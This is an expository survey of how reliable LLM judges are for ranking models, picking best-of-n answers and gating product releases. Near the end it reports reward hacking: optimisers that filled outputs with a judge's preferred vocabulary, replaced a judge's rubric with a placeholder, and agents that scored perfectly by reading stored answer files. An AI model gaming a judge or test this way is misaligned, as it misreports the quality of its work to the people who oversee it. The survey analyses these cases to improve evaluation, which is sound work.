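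An average flip rate of 5% describes few individual items. When Gemini judged Arena-Hard, its verdict on seven in eight items never changed across all the runs. It changed at least once on the other 12.5%, a share called the waver fraction, and on those items two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives the average flip rate of 4.9%.

The judges differed in how many items they wavered on, meaning items where the verdict changed between runs. This waver fraction ranged from about 0.4% for Haiku on Arena-Hard to about 24% for Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2. On the items where a judge wavered, two of its runs disagreed 34% to 40% of the time, for every judge. The waver fraction rises with the number of runs, since every extra run is another chance to catch a change, so it can only be compared between studies that used the same number of runs.

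All these rates may be too low, because Ayyagari did not stop the cloud platform from returning stored replies. If the platform did so more often for Haiku, it accounts for part of that judge's steadiness. All four judges ran on this one platform, and Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget it accepts, so the rates could differ on other platforms or with other settings.

### When a re-run changes the order

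Despite these changed verdicts, every judge kept the same model in first place in all ten runs, and no model moved from beating the reference model to losing to it.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and reversed rankings have −1. Without ties, the share of pairs that swap is (1 − tau)/2. Between two Arena-Hard runs of the same judge, tau averaged 0.98 for Haiku, 0.96 for Gemini, 0.92 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's average of 0.96 means that about one of the 45 pairs of models swapped order.

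Top-K instability is the chance that two runs put different models in the top K places, ignoring the order within that group. The table shows it for Arena-Hard.

| Judge | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 51–62% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 53% |

(The ranges reflect different ways of breaking exact ties at the cut-off.)

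The flip rates on Arena-Hard don't support Ayyagari's explanation that noisier judges caused the reshuffling. Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdicts about as often as Gemini, and Sonnet 4.6 less often. Haiku almost never changed a verdict, yet its top five was unstable because the models in fifth and sixth place were nearly tied. The score gap at the cut-off seems to matter at least as much as the judge's flip rate.

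A near-tie on AlpacaEval 2 shows the same thing: Llama 4 Maverick had a win rate of 39.6% and Llama 3.3 70B had 39.3%. At Gemini's flip rate, judge noise gives the difference between two win rates a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a 0.3-point lead should reverse in roughly a third of runs. The lead reversed in four of the ten runs.

### Which neighbouring ranks can be told apart

Even a ranking that never changes on a re-run might change with different prompts. Ayyagari tested each pair of neighbours in the table with a paired bootstrap, a method that imitates new samples by redrawing from the existing one:

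1. Draw 500 prompts at random from the benchmark's 500, allowing repeats, and use the same draw for both models.
2. For each drawn prompt, pick one of the ten judge runs at random.
3. Recalculate both win rates and record whether the higher-ranked model still leads.
4. Repeat this 20,000 times.

The test fails to distinguish two models if the higher-ranked one leads in fewer than 95% of the repeats. In a table of ten models, between two and seven of the nine neighbouring pairs failed the test, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

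Ayyagari ran the test two other ways to find the cause. One version averaged each prompt's ten verdicts, which removes nearly all the judge noise, and redrew only the prompts. The other kept the prompts fixed and redrew only the judge runs. The table shows how many of the nine pairs failed each version.

| Benchmark and judge | Only prompts vary | Only judge runs vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
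| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The first two columns don't add up to the third because they mostly count the same pairs. Judge noise makes the order uncertain for the pairs with the smallest leads, and the limited number of prompts already makes those uncertain. Judge noise added another pair in only one of the seven rows.

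Running the same judge again would therefore break almost none of these ties. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many prompts, according to the variance formula for a win rate. New answers to the old prompts might also help, because each prompt had only one stored answer per model, so the "only prompts vary" column includes any chance variation in those answers.

Ayyagari concludes that a lead of less than 3 percentage points on Arena-Hard does not show that one model is better. For MT-Bench, the threshold is 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. These thresholds depend on the number of prompts, and the number of adjacent pairs too close to rank depends on which models are in the table. Ten models of widely different ability would produce few such pairs, while ten recent flagship models might produce more than seven.

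The mix of prompts matters as well as the number. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) studied five benchmarks with fixed correct answers and no judge. They rescored hundreds of models using only the questions that least favoured any model family, after allowing for ability. The overall rankings hardly changed (tau of at least 0.90). But on four of the benchmarks, among pairs of models from different families that had scored within one point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped places. Random sets of questions of the same size and similar difficulty typically swapped 11% to 25% of such pairs. A bootstrap redraws prompts from the same mix, so it can understate the uncertainty for a reader whose own prompts are of a different kind.

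### Changing the judge

Replacing the judge changed the order far more than re-running it did.

| Judges compared | Tau on Arena-Hard | Pairs reversed, out of 45 | Tau on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 8 | 0.96 |
| Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 13 | – |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.91 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 10 | – |
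| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 5 | – |

Gemini and the two Sonnet judges put 18% to 29% of the Arena-Hard model pairs in opposite orders. Those figures may overstate the disagreement on a typical leaderboard. A limit of 2,048 tokens cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and judges may differ in how harshly they treat an unfinished answer. The limit barely affected AlpacaEval 2, where the judges agreed much more. The 29% is also imprecise, because it corresponds to a tau of 0.42, which is not significantly different from zero with only ten models.

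Another weakness in the design is that the reference model's answer always came first. A judge that favours the first position would lower every model's win rate, and by different amounts if some models have more close comparisons than others. Ayyagari swapped the order in a pilot and the winner stayed the same, but one of the two models in that test was clearly better than the other.

Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings that a reader might expect, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Most were based on how companies position their own models or on public leaderboards. Twelve held in all ten runs with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held in every run of every judge that tested them.

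| Why the ordering failed | Expected orderings |
|---|---|
| Judges disagreed about the winner | Gemini 2.5 Flash over Flash-Lite; Claude Opus 4.5 over Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro over Qwen3-235B |
| One judge's winner changed between runs | Claude Opus 4.5 over Haiku 4.5; Llama 4 Maverick over Llama 3.3 70B |
| Every judge preferred the other model | Qwen3-235B over Qwen3-Next-80B; Claude Opus 4.5 over Qwen3-235B |

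This survival rule is strict. One contrary run out of as many as 40 counts as a failure, and adding a judge can lower the total but never raise it. If an ordering only has to hold in the majority of each judge's runs, 13 orderings hold under Gemini alone and 10 under all the judges. Some of the expectations may also have been wrong. The last one in the table depends on answer length. Opus 4.5's answers were 43% shorter than Qwen3-235B's, and some judges preferred Opus 4.5 when Ayyagari compared answers of similar length.

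Only the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B. This could be because of self-preference or because it treated unfinished answers differently from the other judges, and the study can't separate the two.

### Which judge to believe

Ayyagari's study has no human verdicts, so it can't show which judge's ranking was closer to what people prefer. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which a user had voted for one of two answers. Five judges saw each pair of answers in both orders, and a judge's choice counted as a win only if it was the same both times. The comparisons covered nine models in 33 pairings, and the human votes showed a significant winner in 23 of them.

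| Judge | Tau with the human ranking | Significant winners that matched the human one | Pairings never settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 22 of 23 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 7 of 14 | 16 |

The last column counts the pairings, out of 23, in which samples of up to 100 verdicts did not reliably pick the human winner. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to pick it reliably in 22 of the 23. When a judge's preferences differed from the voters', more verdicts did not help, so the choice of judge mattered more than sample size.

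In this study, requiring a second judge from another company to agree with the first helped only when one of the two was poor. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree removed most of Luna's mistakes, and seven of the eight remaining conclusions were right, but it left 15 of the 23 pairings with no conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairings and made the same single mistake, so checking one against the other added nothing. A reader without human labels can't tell whether a second judge is removing mistakes or repeating them.

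The table doesn't show that the cheaper judges were more accurate. Each comparison has a single user's vote, and that user may have preferred a pleasant style to a correct answer. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, so it might have done better at normal settings.

Sometimes a new judge changes the scores more than the ranking. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personalised AI models, re-graded 11 models with a second judge. The second judge gave most of them lower scores, but the rank correlation with the original was 0.91 for one measure and 0.66 for another. Publishing this check lets readers see how much each ranking depends on the judge.

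### Reading tiers instead of exact ranks

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading most rankings as tiers, groups of models that the data can't separate. The researchers, from the German state-owned technology company Bundesdruckerei, tested 39 models on German-language tasks for public administration. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each model, then counted how many of the 38 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking had intervals that didn't overlap.

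| Task | Neighbouring pairs told apart | Models in the top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 7 of 38 | 1 |
| Question answering | 2 of 38 | 16 |
| Topic extraction | 1 of 38 | 7 |
| All three combined | 6 of 38 | 10 |

They make an exception for summarisation, where they consider individual ranks meaningful. That holds for first place, but most of the other neighbouring ranks overlapped in summarisation too.

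Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap finds too many ties. Two independent scores with the same standard error must differ by 3.9 standard errors before their 95% intervals separate, while a direct test of the difference requires only 2.8. The two methods diverge further when the same prompts are hard for both models, which is why Ayyagari recommends testing paired differences. The tiers also depend on how the benchmark combines its datasets. *MÖVE* gives small and large datasets equal weight, and weighting them by size would shrink the top tier for question answering from 16 models to 4.

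GPT-4o mini judged several of the measures in *MÖVE*. When Dalerci and colleagues re-ran it on the same item, its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 to 0.22 across three different judges. Much of the variation between judges came from differences in strictness. GPT-4o mini gave the lowest score for faithfulness to the source on 90% of the samples, because it rejected claims that the source implied but did not state. Dalerci and colleagues argue that such strictness may suit public administration, so a reader should check that the judge's standard fits the intended use.

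The wording of the task also affected the ranking. When fifteen models summarised the same documents under three different instructions, some moved by up to seven places, but the strongest and weakest groups stayed separate.

A publisher can also give each model a range of possible ranks. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats the order of two models as settled only if the confidence interval for their difference excludes zero. If two of the other nine models are clearly better than model X and five are clearly worse, X's range is third to fifth.

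With 45 pairs, about two would look different by chance even if all ten models were equally good. A stricter threshold prevents this. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes testing every pair on the same items and applying Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, then relaxes the threshold slightly for each result after that.

### Why the winner's score is too high

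The model in first place is usually good, but often lucky too. If ten equally good models had independent errors, the highest score would be 1.54 standard errors too high on average. With 500 prompts and win rates near 50%, that is about 3.4 percentage points. The excess is smaller when the same prompts are hard for all the models.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate this excess by repeatedly drawing a smaller set of tasks, ranking the models on it and comparing the winner's score on that set with its original score. They then scale the difference down to match the full benchmark. Across 14 benchmarks, including the judge-scored AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, they estimate that the leader's score was 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. To check the method, they ranked models on half the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in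 the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

The same redrawn samples show how often each model comes first. On SWE-bench Verified, which scores code with tests instead of a judge, two models tied for the lead at 79.2%. Each came first in about 30% of the samples, and the third-placed model came first in 26%.

Xu and colleagues build tiers from 80% rank intervals. Starting with the top model, they add the next one as long as all the intervals in the tier share at least one rank. This put 13 of the 173 models on SWE-bench Verified in the leading tier, and 12 of the 14 benchmarks had more than one model in that tier. Using wider 95% intervals would generally make the tiers larger. The method accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks, so any advantage a judge gives to the leader's style stays in the corrected score.

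### Verdicts that the rubric doesn't explain

A ranking can be precise and still measure something other than what its publisher intended. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare Arena-Hard answers using a rubric, a written list of criteria. The judges scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers tested how well the five scores predicted that verdict, allowing for different weights and for interactions between criteria.

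The criteria left 26% of the variance in the overall verdicts unexplained when GPT-4o mini was the judge, and about 90% when the judge was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with its reasoning turned off. Models' scores on most of the criteria also had rank correlations above 0.93, so a table with separate columns for style and correctness may show nearly the same information twice.

Unexplained variance may be error, but the judge may also have responded to something useful that the rubric left out, or the five-level scores may have been too coarse to capture the basis for its judgments. In all of these cases, a reader can't assume that the winner is the best model by the published criteria. The study covers a single benchmark, and its judges are old or small by current standards, so a publisher would need to repeat the check with its own judge.

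Feuer and colleagues also argue that leaderboard ratings hide this problem. Arena-Hard converts verdicts into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each LLM a single strength and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference in their strengths. After this step, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. The conversion does discard information about cycles. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all by the same margin, the three get the same rating. But averaging hundreds of noisy verdicts would raise the share of variance explained even without a Bradley–Terry model, so the 99.8% is weak evidence that the Bradley–Terry model hides the problem.

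### Choosing a model from the table

A reader who has only the published table can still narrow down the choice:

1. Find out which judge graded the answers, how many prompts it used and what instructions it had. Check that the prompts and the judge's standard resemble the intended use.
2. Group the models near the top. For win rates on 500 prompts, treat a gap below 3 points as a tie. A gap above about 6 points is probably real for that judge, even without results for each prompt. If the comparison is between the leader and all nine other models, a safer threshold is about 9 points.
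3. Look for results from a judge of another family. Keep any model that reaches the top group under either judge, unless human votes show that one of the judges is unsuitable.
4. Choose within that group on price, speed or other needs, or compare the finalists on new prompts from the intended use, with people labelling some of the answers.
5. Expect the chosen model to score somewhat lower than it did in the table, especially if it came first.

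Suppose a table shows win rates of 62%, 60%, 57% and 51% on 500 prompts. The first two models are effectively tied. The third is 5 points behind the leader, which is too little to drop it unless results for each prompt show a clear difference. The fourth is 11 points behind, which is enough to drop it if the judge is suitable. Anand estimated that a lead must be 10 points to hold across judges, and this gap is slightly larger.

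### What the publisher should report

Ayyagari proposes a minimum standard for leaderboards, and the other studies suggest some additions. A publisher should report:

- **The set-up:** the exact version of the judge, its instructions and reasoning budget, the order of the answers, and the share of answers that a length limit cut off.
- **The raw results:** every verdict for every prompt and run, so that readers can test the pairs they care about.
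- **The judge's stability:** the flip rate, the waver fraction and the number of runs, with stored replies turned off. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, but for a steady judge two are enough, and the rest of the money is better spent on new prompts.
- **Ties:** tiers or rank intervals based on paired differences, with a correction for the number of comparisons.
- **Other judges:** the ranking under at least one judge from a different family, and the agreement of each judge with human votes on a sample of the prompts.
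- **The leader's score:** an estimate of how much of it is due to luck.
- **The rubric:** how well the scores on the stated criteria predict the overall verdict.

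## Choosing one answer from several by a judge's verdict

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to the same prompt, with sampling turned on so that they differ. A judge scores the answers individually or compares them in pairs, and the software returns the winner, choosing at random if several tie for the top score. Each verdict decides what one user receives, so mistakes on different prompts don't cancel as they can in an average.

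*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that if a judge scores every answer to a prompt 10 points too high, its average score is wrong but its choice stays the same. If it scores only one of the answers 10 points too high, that answer may be chosen over a better one. Correcting a judge's average score therefore doesn't make it better at choosing.

### A judge that captured 21% of the possible gain

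*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested selection on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Meta's Llama models, and GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. The dataset also supplied a reference score for each answer, which the study used as the measure of true quality.

The main result is the judge's recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that it achieves:

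recovery = (average quality of the judge's choices − average of random choices) / (average of the best answers − average of random choices)

Across all the answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But its recovery was only 21.0%, and it picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

In Landesberg's example, four answers to one prompt have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the first. If the judge gives all four the same score, the software picks at random, and the expected quality is about 0.74. Recovering 21% of the gap between random and perfect choice would raise this to only 0.78. A judge that always picked the second-best answer would get 0.70, worse than random choice.

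### Why the overall correlation was misleading

Each score is the sum of the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. All the candidates for a prompt share the same average, so only the deviations affect which one wins. The overall correlation mixes the two:

overall correlation = √(B₁B₂) × correlation between prompt averages + √(W₁W₂) × correlation within prompts

B₁ and B₂ are the shares of variance between prompts in the judge's scores and the reference scores, respectively. W₁ and W₂ are the corresponding shares within prompts.

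In this dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The correlation within prompts was 0.27, so the last term is √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06. The other 0.41 came from the judge giving higher scores on prompts whose answers were better overall. With the same variance shares, a judge that tracked the prompts' average reference scores perfectly but ranked the answers to each prompt at random would have an overall correlation of 0.77 and a recovery of zero.

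If quality and scores follow normal distributions and there are no ties, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. The highest of four scores is on average about 1.03 standard deviations above the prompt's mean. With a correlation of 0.27, the true quality of that answer is on average 0.27 × 1.03, or about 0.28, standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.03 for a perfect choice.

This predicts a recovery of 27%, compared with the 21% that Landesberg measured. Ties explain much of the shortfall. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. The paper also reports a tie for the top score on 99% of prompts. That is surprising, because a third of the pairs had different scores and some of those should have produced a clear winner.

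Landesberg calls ties a major bottleneck, but the weak correlation within prompts looks like the larger problem. By this calculation, removing the ties would add only about 6 points, unless finer scores also raised the correlation. In a test on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut ties for the top score from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Scoring every answer once and rescoring only the top two when they were close gave nearly the same accuracy, 51.0%, with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

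A better judge helps much more. Landesberg tested five others on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery was within six points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge, as the simple model predicts. All these judges are old, so newer ones may do better. The reference scores are also imperfect, and Landesberg describes them as proxies for true quality.

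The choice of candidate answers can make a judge look much better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at telling the good answers apart. A test of a judge should therefore use answers as similar to each other as those it will choose between in use.

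Small differences can be hard for judges to detect even when they matter. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) took the work of AI research agents and edited one step or passage to introduce a specific fault. Fourteen judges then scored the original and the faulty version separately. No judge scored the original higher more than 55% of the time in any of the three categories of fault. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 53% of faults in tool use, 35% in reports and 19% in reasoning. Equal scores counted as failures, so these rates don't mean that the judges usually preferred the faulty version.

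### Comparing the answers in pairs

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still prefer one when asked to compare them directly. Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers that it had also scored separately. Direct comparison reduced the share of ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. On pairs where GPT-5's separate scores tied but the reference scores differed, the direct comparisons were 78.5% accurate.

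The 61.2% figure is for choosing between two answers, and 500 of the pairs were easy because one answer was deliberately unhelpful. With four answers, the best one has to beat three others. If the judge gets each comparison right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the best answer wins all three only 51% of the time.

Landesberg's tests on four answers gave conflicting results:

| Test | Recovery from scores | Recovery from comparisons |
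|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 3,741 prompts, some pairs compared | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5, 40 prompts, all six pairs compared | 79.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts, all six pairs compared | 26.2% | 12.3% |

Comparing all six pairs used more than twice as many tokens as scoring the four answers, and gave worse results with both judges. But the 40 prompts are a small sample and a poor guide to other prompts, since GPT-5's recovery from scores was 80% in this small test and 21% in the large one. A team choosing between scores and comparisons needs to try both on its own candidates.

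A finer scale may also help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judges assess answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria. Ratings from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties than true/false verdicts in all eight settings, though they were not consistently more accurate. Best-of-n selection by a judge also improved the answers. This is compatible with Landesberg's results, because any recovery above zero is an improvement over choosing at random.

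### When all the answers come from one model

Products often draw all candidates from the same model, which tends to make them more alike. Landesberg tested this setup in a pilot with 24 prompts and four answers to each from Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge picked the best answer 27.4% of the time and its recovery was 2.2%, almost no better than chance.

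A pilot of 24 prompts is far too small to estimate recovery precisely. When Landesberg used the reference scores for only 10% of the main dataset, about 500 prompts with four answers each, the 95% confidence interval for recovery still ran from 17% to 29%. The pilot does show that a high overall correlation, even one of 0.70, doesn't guarantee that a judge is useful for selection.

### Showing the judge two identical answers

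A simple test of a pairwise judge is to show it the same answer twice. The correct verdict is a tie, so any other verdict is a false preference. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls these false preferences "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in darkness.

Two Qwen judges were tested on 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that labels one answer to each task as better. Each judge worked under a neutral instruction and a strict one, which told it to choose a winner only if the difference was important. A judge passed if its false preference rate was below 5% with 95% confidence. Neither judge had any false preferences under either instruction, but with 102 tasks, that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 2.9%.

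A judge that always declares a tie would also pass, so Usami and colleagues separately measured how often each judge chose the better of two different answers. A judge passed this second test if the lower confidence limit on that rate was at least 75%. Both judges passed under the neutral instruction and failed under the strict one, although one missed by only half a percentage point.

The reverse can also happen. On the same tasks with the neutral instruction, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b chose the better answer 89% of the time but had two false preferences, a rate of 2%. The upper confidence limit on that rate was 6%, so it narrowly failed the identical-answer test.

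The type of input also affects how often a judge picks a winner when it should declare a tie. Llama 3.1 8B correctly declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical text, but picked a winner on all 80 pairs of empty or blank answers. Reporting only the combined false preference rate of 67% would have hidden this difference. The simplest remedy is to have the software remove blank answers before judging.

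### Pricing wrong choices, ties and invalid outputs

Usami and colleagues combine the results of both tests into an expected loss. Let c be the share of comparisons in which the two answers are identical:

expected loss = c × (false preferences × their cost + invalid outputs × their cost) + (1 − c) × (wrong choices × their cost + ties × their cost + invalid outputs × their cost)

The calculation uses a rate for each kind of error, measured separately for identical and different answers. An output is invalid if the software can't read it as a verdict. Invalid outputs can be common. For example, a version of Mistral's Devstral Small 2 wrapped 211 of its 612 verdicts in formatting that the software did not accept.

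The table shows the verdicts of Qwen2.5 32B on pairs of different answers.

| Instruction | Correct | Tie | Wrong | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Strict | 120 | 67 | 16 | 1 |

Suppose the answers always differ and a wrong or invalid verdict has a loss of 1. If a tie has a loss of 0.1, the expected loss per comparison is 0.17 with the neutral instruction and 0.12 with the strict one. If a tie has a loss of 0.5, the expected losses are 0.17 with the neutral instruction and 0.25 with the strict one. The strict instruction is better only when the loss from a tie is less than about 0.27.

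In best-of-two selection, software that breaks ties at random picks the worse answer half the time. The expected loss from a tie is therefore 0.5, and the neutral instruction is better. The loss might be smaller if the software can pass the pair to a person.

These costs are assumptions, and the researchers haven't tested whether choosing a judge by this formula reduces losses in a real product. The rates also need to be measured on the kind of task the judge will be used for. On a larger set of 485 tasks, another Qwen judge passed both tests overall under the strict instruction, but on tasks that required following precise instructions, it chose the labelled answer in only 38% of comparisons.

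### Putting checks ahead of the judge

A team can also limit which answers the judge is allowed to choose. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, did this for questions that came with source documents:

1. Start with the answer that most of the candidates gave.
2. Replace it with the judge's choice only if that choice appears word for word in the documents and the majority answer does not.
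3. If neither appears, use an answer worked out separately, provided that it does appear.
4. Otherwise, keep the majority answer.

For arithmetic, their software returns a separately calculated answer if it passes a consistency check, and the majority answer if it doesn't.

The tests used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. A model with 3 billion parameters generated the candidate answers, and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 judged them. The final test, run after the rules were set, used 30 new HotpotQA questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

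| Method | GSM8K, 500 questions | HotpotQA, 300 questions | HotpotQA, final 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 55.4 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| Majority answer | 55.8 | 15.3 | 20.0 |
| Judge alone | 56.8 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
| Checks ahead of the judge | 58.2 | 17.3 | 26.7 |

The judge alone was hardly better than a majority vote on the large sets and worse on the final 30 questions, where it got three right and the majority got six, a gap of only three questions. With the checks, the software kept the majority answer on 22 of the 30, replaced it with the judge's choice on four, and replaced it with a separately worked-out answer on the other four. These replacements added two correct answers and lost none.

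Zhang, Goel and Ahmad credit the improvement to limiting the judge's authority, but it may also come from the separately worked-out answers, which give their method an extra candidate that the other methods could not return. On GSM8K, the final rule does not use the judge's preference, so the gain there shows the value of checking a calculation.

Finding an answer in a document is also weak evidence that the answer is right. The paper gives the example of a fluent argument that names Dubai as the capital of Qatar. That answer would pass the check if a retrieved document mentioned Dubai for any reason, while a correct answer worded differently from the document would fail. Even so, the check limits how a judge can do harm, because the judge's choice can replace a correct majority answer only if it appears in the documents and the correct answer does not.

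### Optimising against the same judge for many rounds

Sampling more answers makes it more likely that at least one is good, but also that at least one exploits a flaw in the judge's scoring. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a phrase that always earns the top score, whatever their quality. The chance that at least one of n answers contains it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4% for four answers and 63% for 100.

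Repeated optimisation makes this worse because each round starts from the winners of the last. Suppose that after each round of best-of-four selection, a developer adjusts the model so that its answers contain the phrase as often as the winning answers did:

| Round | Winners containing the phrase |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 92% |

The judge is no worse in round 4 than in round 1. Keeping the highest-scoring answers is enough to spread the flaw, even if nothing in the process detects it. The same can happen when training changes the model. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies how training against a judge without reference answers can reward persuasive answers over correct ones.

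*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several cases from systems that review contracts and code. In these systems, one model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. One rewrite led the model to fill every explanation with the judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge then passed 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, but the system was no better at identifying defects.

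In another case, the optimiser was adjusting a judge to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. It replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped producing readable scores. The software recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 for every item. These default scores were slightly closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the software selected the broken version as the best.

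As a remedy, Wahi runs fixed checks before a model reviews each change. The checks limit the number of edits and examples, look for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the output format still works. If a change fails, the reviewing model can't approve it. If it passes and the reviewing model accepts it, the software re-runs the tests and reverses the change if the pass rate drops.

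Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals. In six of them, the reviewing model had approved a change that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The total probably overstates what the checks prevented, because it includes the deleted rubric, which a person caught, and two changes that broke a limit on examples when the optimiser had not been told about the limit.

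Re-running can't reveal whether a change raises the score by exploiting the judge, so Wahi also keeps some test cases hidden from the optimiser. In the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones, which suggests a real improvement. But if the same judge grades the hidden cases, a change that exploits it on every case will raise both rates. Detecting that requires human labels or another measure that doesn't depend on the judge.

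Another safeguard is a test case that a system can pass only by cheating. Wahi discovered its value by accident, when agents scored 100% on 47 contract cases, including one whose expected answer was plainly wrong. The agents had found the answers in stored files, and they scored 68.1% without access to those files.

These observations come from working systems, with no comparison group that ran without the checks. Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, each result came from a single run, and all the models belonged to one family. The observations show that an optimiser can find a judge's errors in practice, but not how often it will.

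## Releasing a product change on judge-scored tests

Suppose a team edits the prompt of its customer-support assistant, and the share of test replies that an LLM judge passes rises by 4 percentage points. The team can ship the change, drop it, or run an A/B test, which randomly gives users the old or new version and compares the outcomes.

At Meta, each trial with users takes seven days to produce a result, as Li, Nath and colleagues report in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026). According to Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, only about 12% of the company's A/B tests end in a shipped improvement. Replacing some of these trials with a judge score would save a lot of time, but a team first needs evidence that changes in the score predict outcomes for users.

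### What agreement with people leaves out

A judge can agree with human reviewers on every reply and still be a poor guide to releases. Suppose both check whether a reply follows company policy, and a new prompt makes more replies follow it but also makes them longer. The score rises and every verdict is right, even though more customers give up and ask for a person.

Schultzberg (2026) argues in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that a team needs to know whether the past changes that raised the score most also helped users most. He calls this trial-level surrogacy, a term from medical research. In medicine, a blood marker can correlate with survival across patients even if drugs that improve the marker don't help patients live longer.

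| Claim | What it is about | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is right about single outputs | Individual answers | Agreement with human labels |
| The benchmark is right about whole models | Different models | Its ranking matches people's preferences |
| Trial-level surrogacy | Changes to one product | Score changes paired with A/B results |

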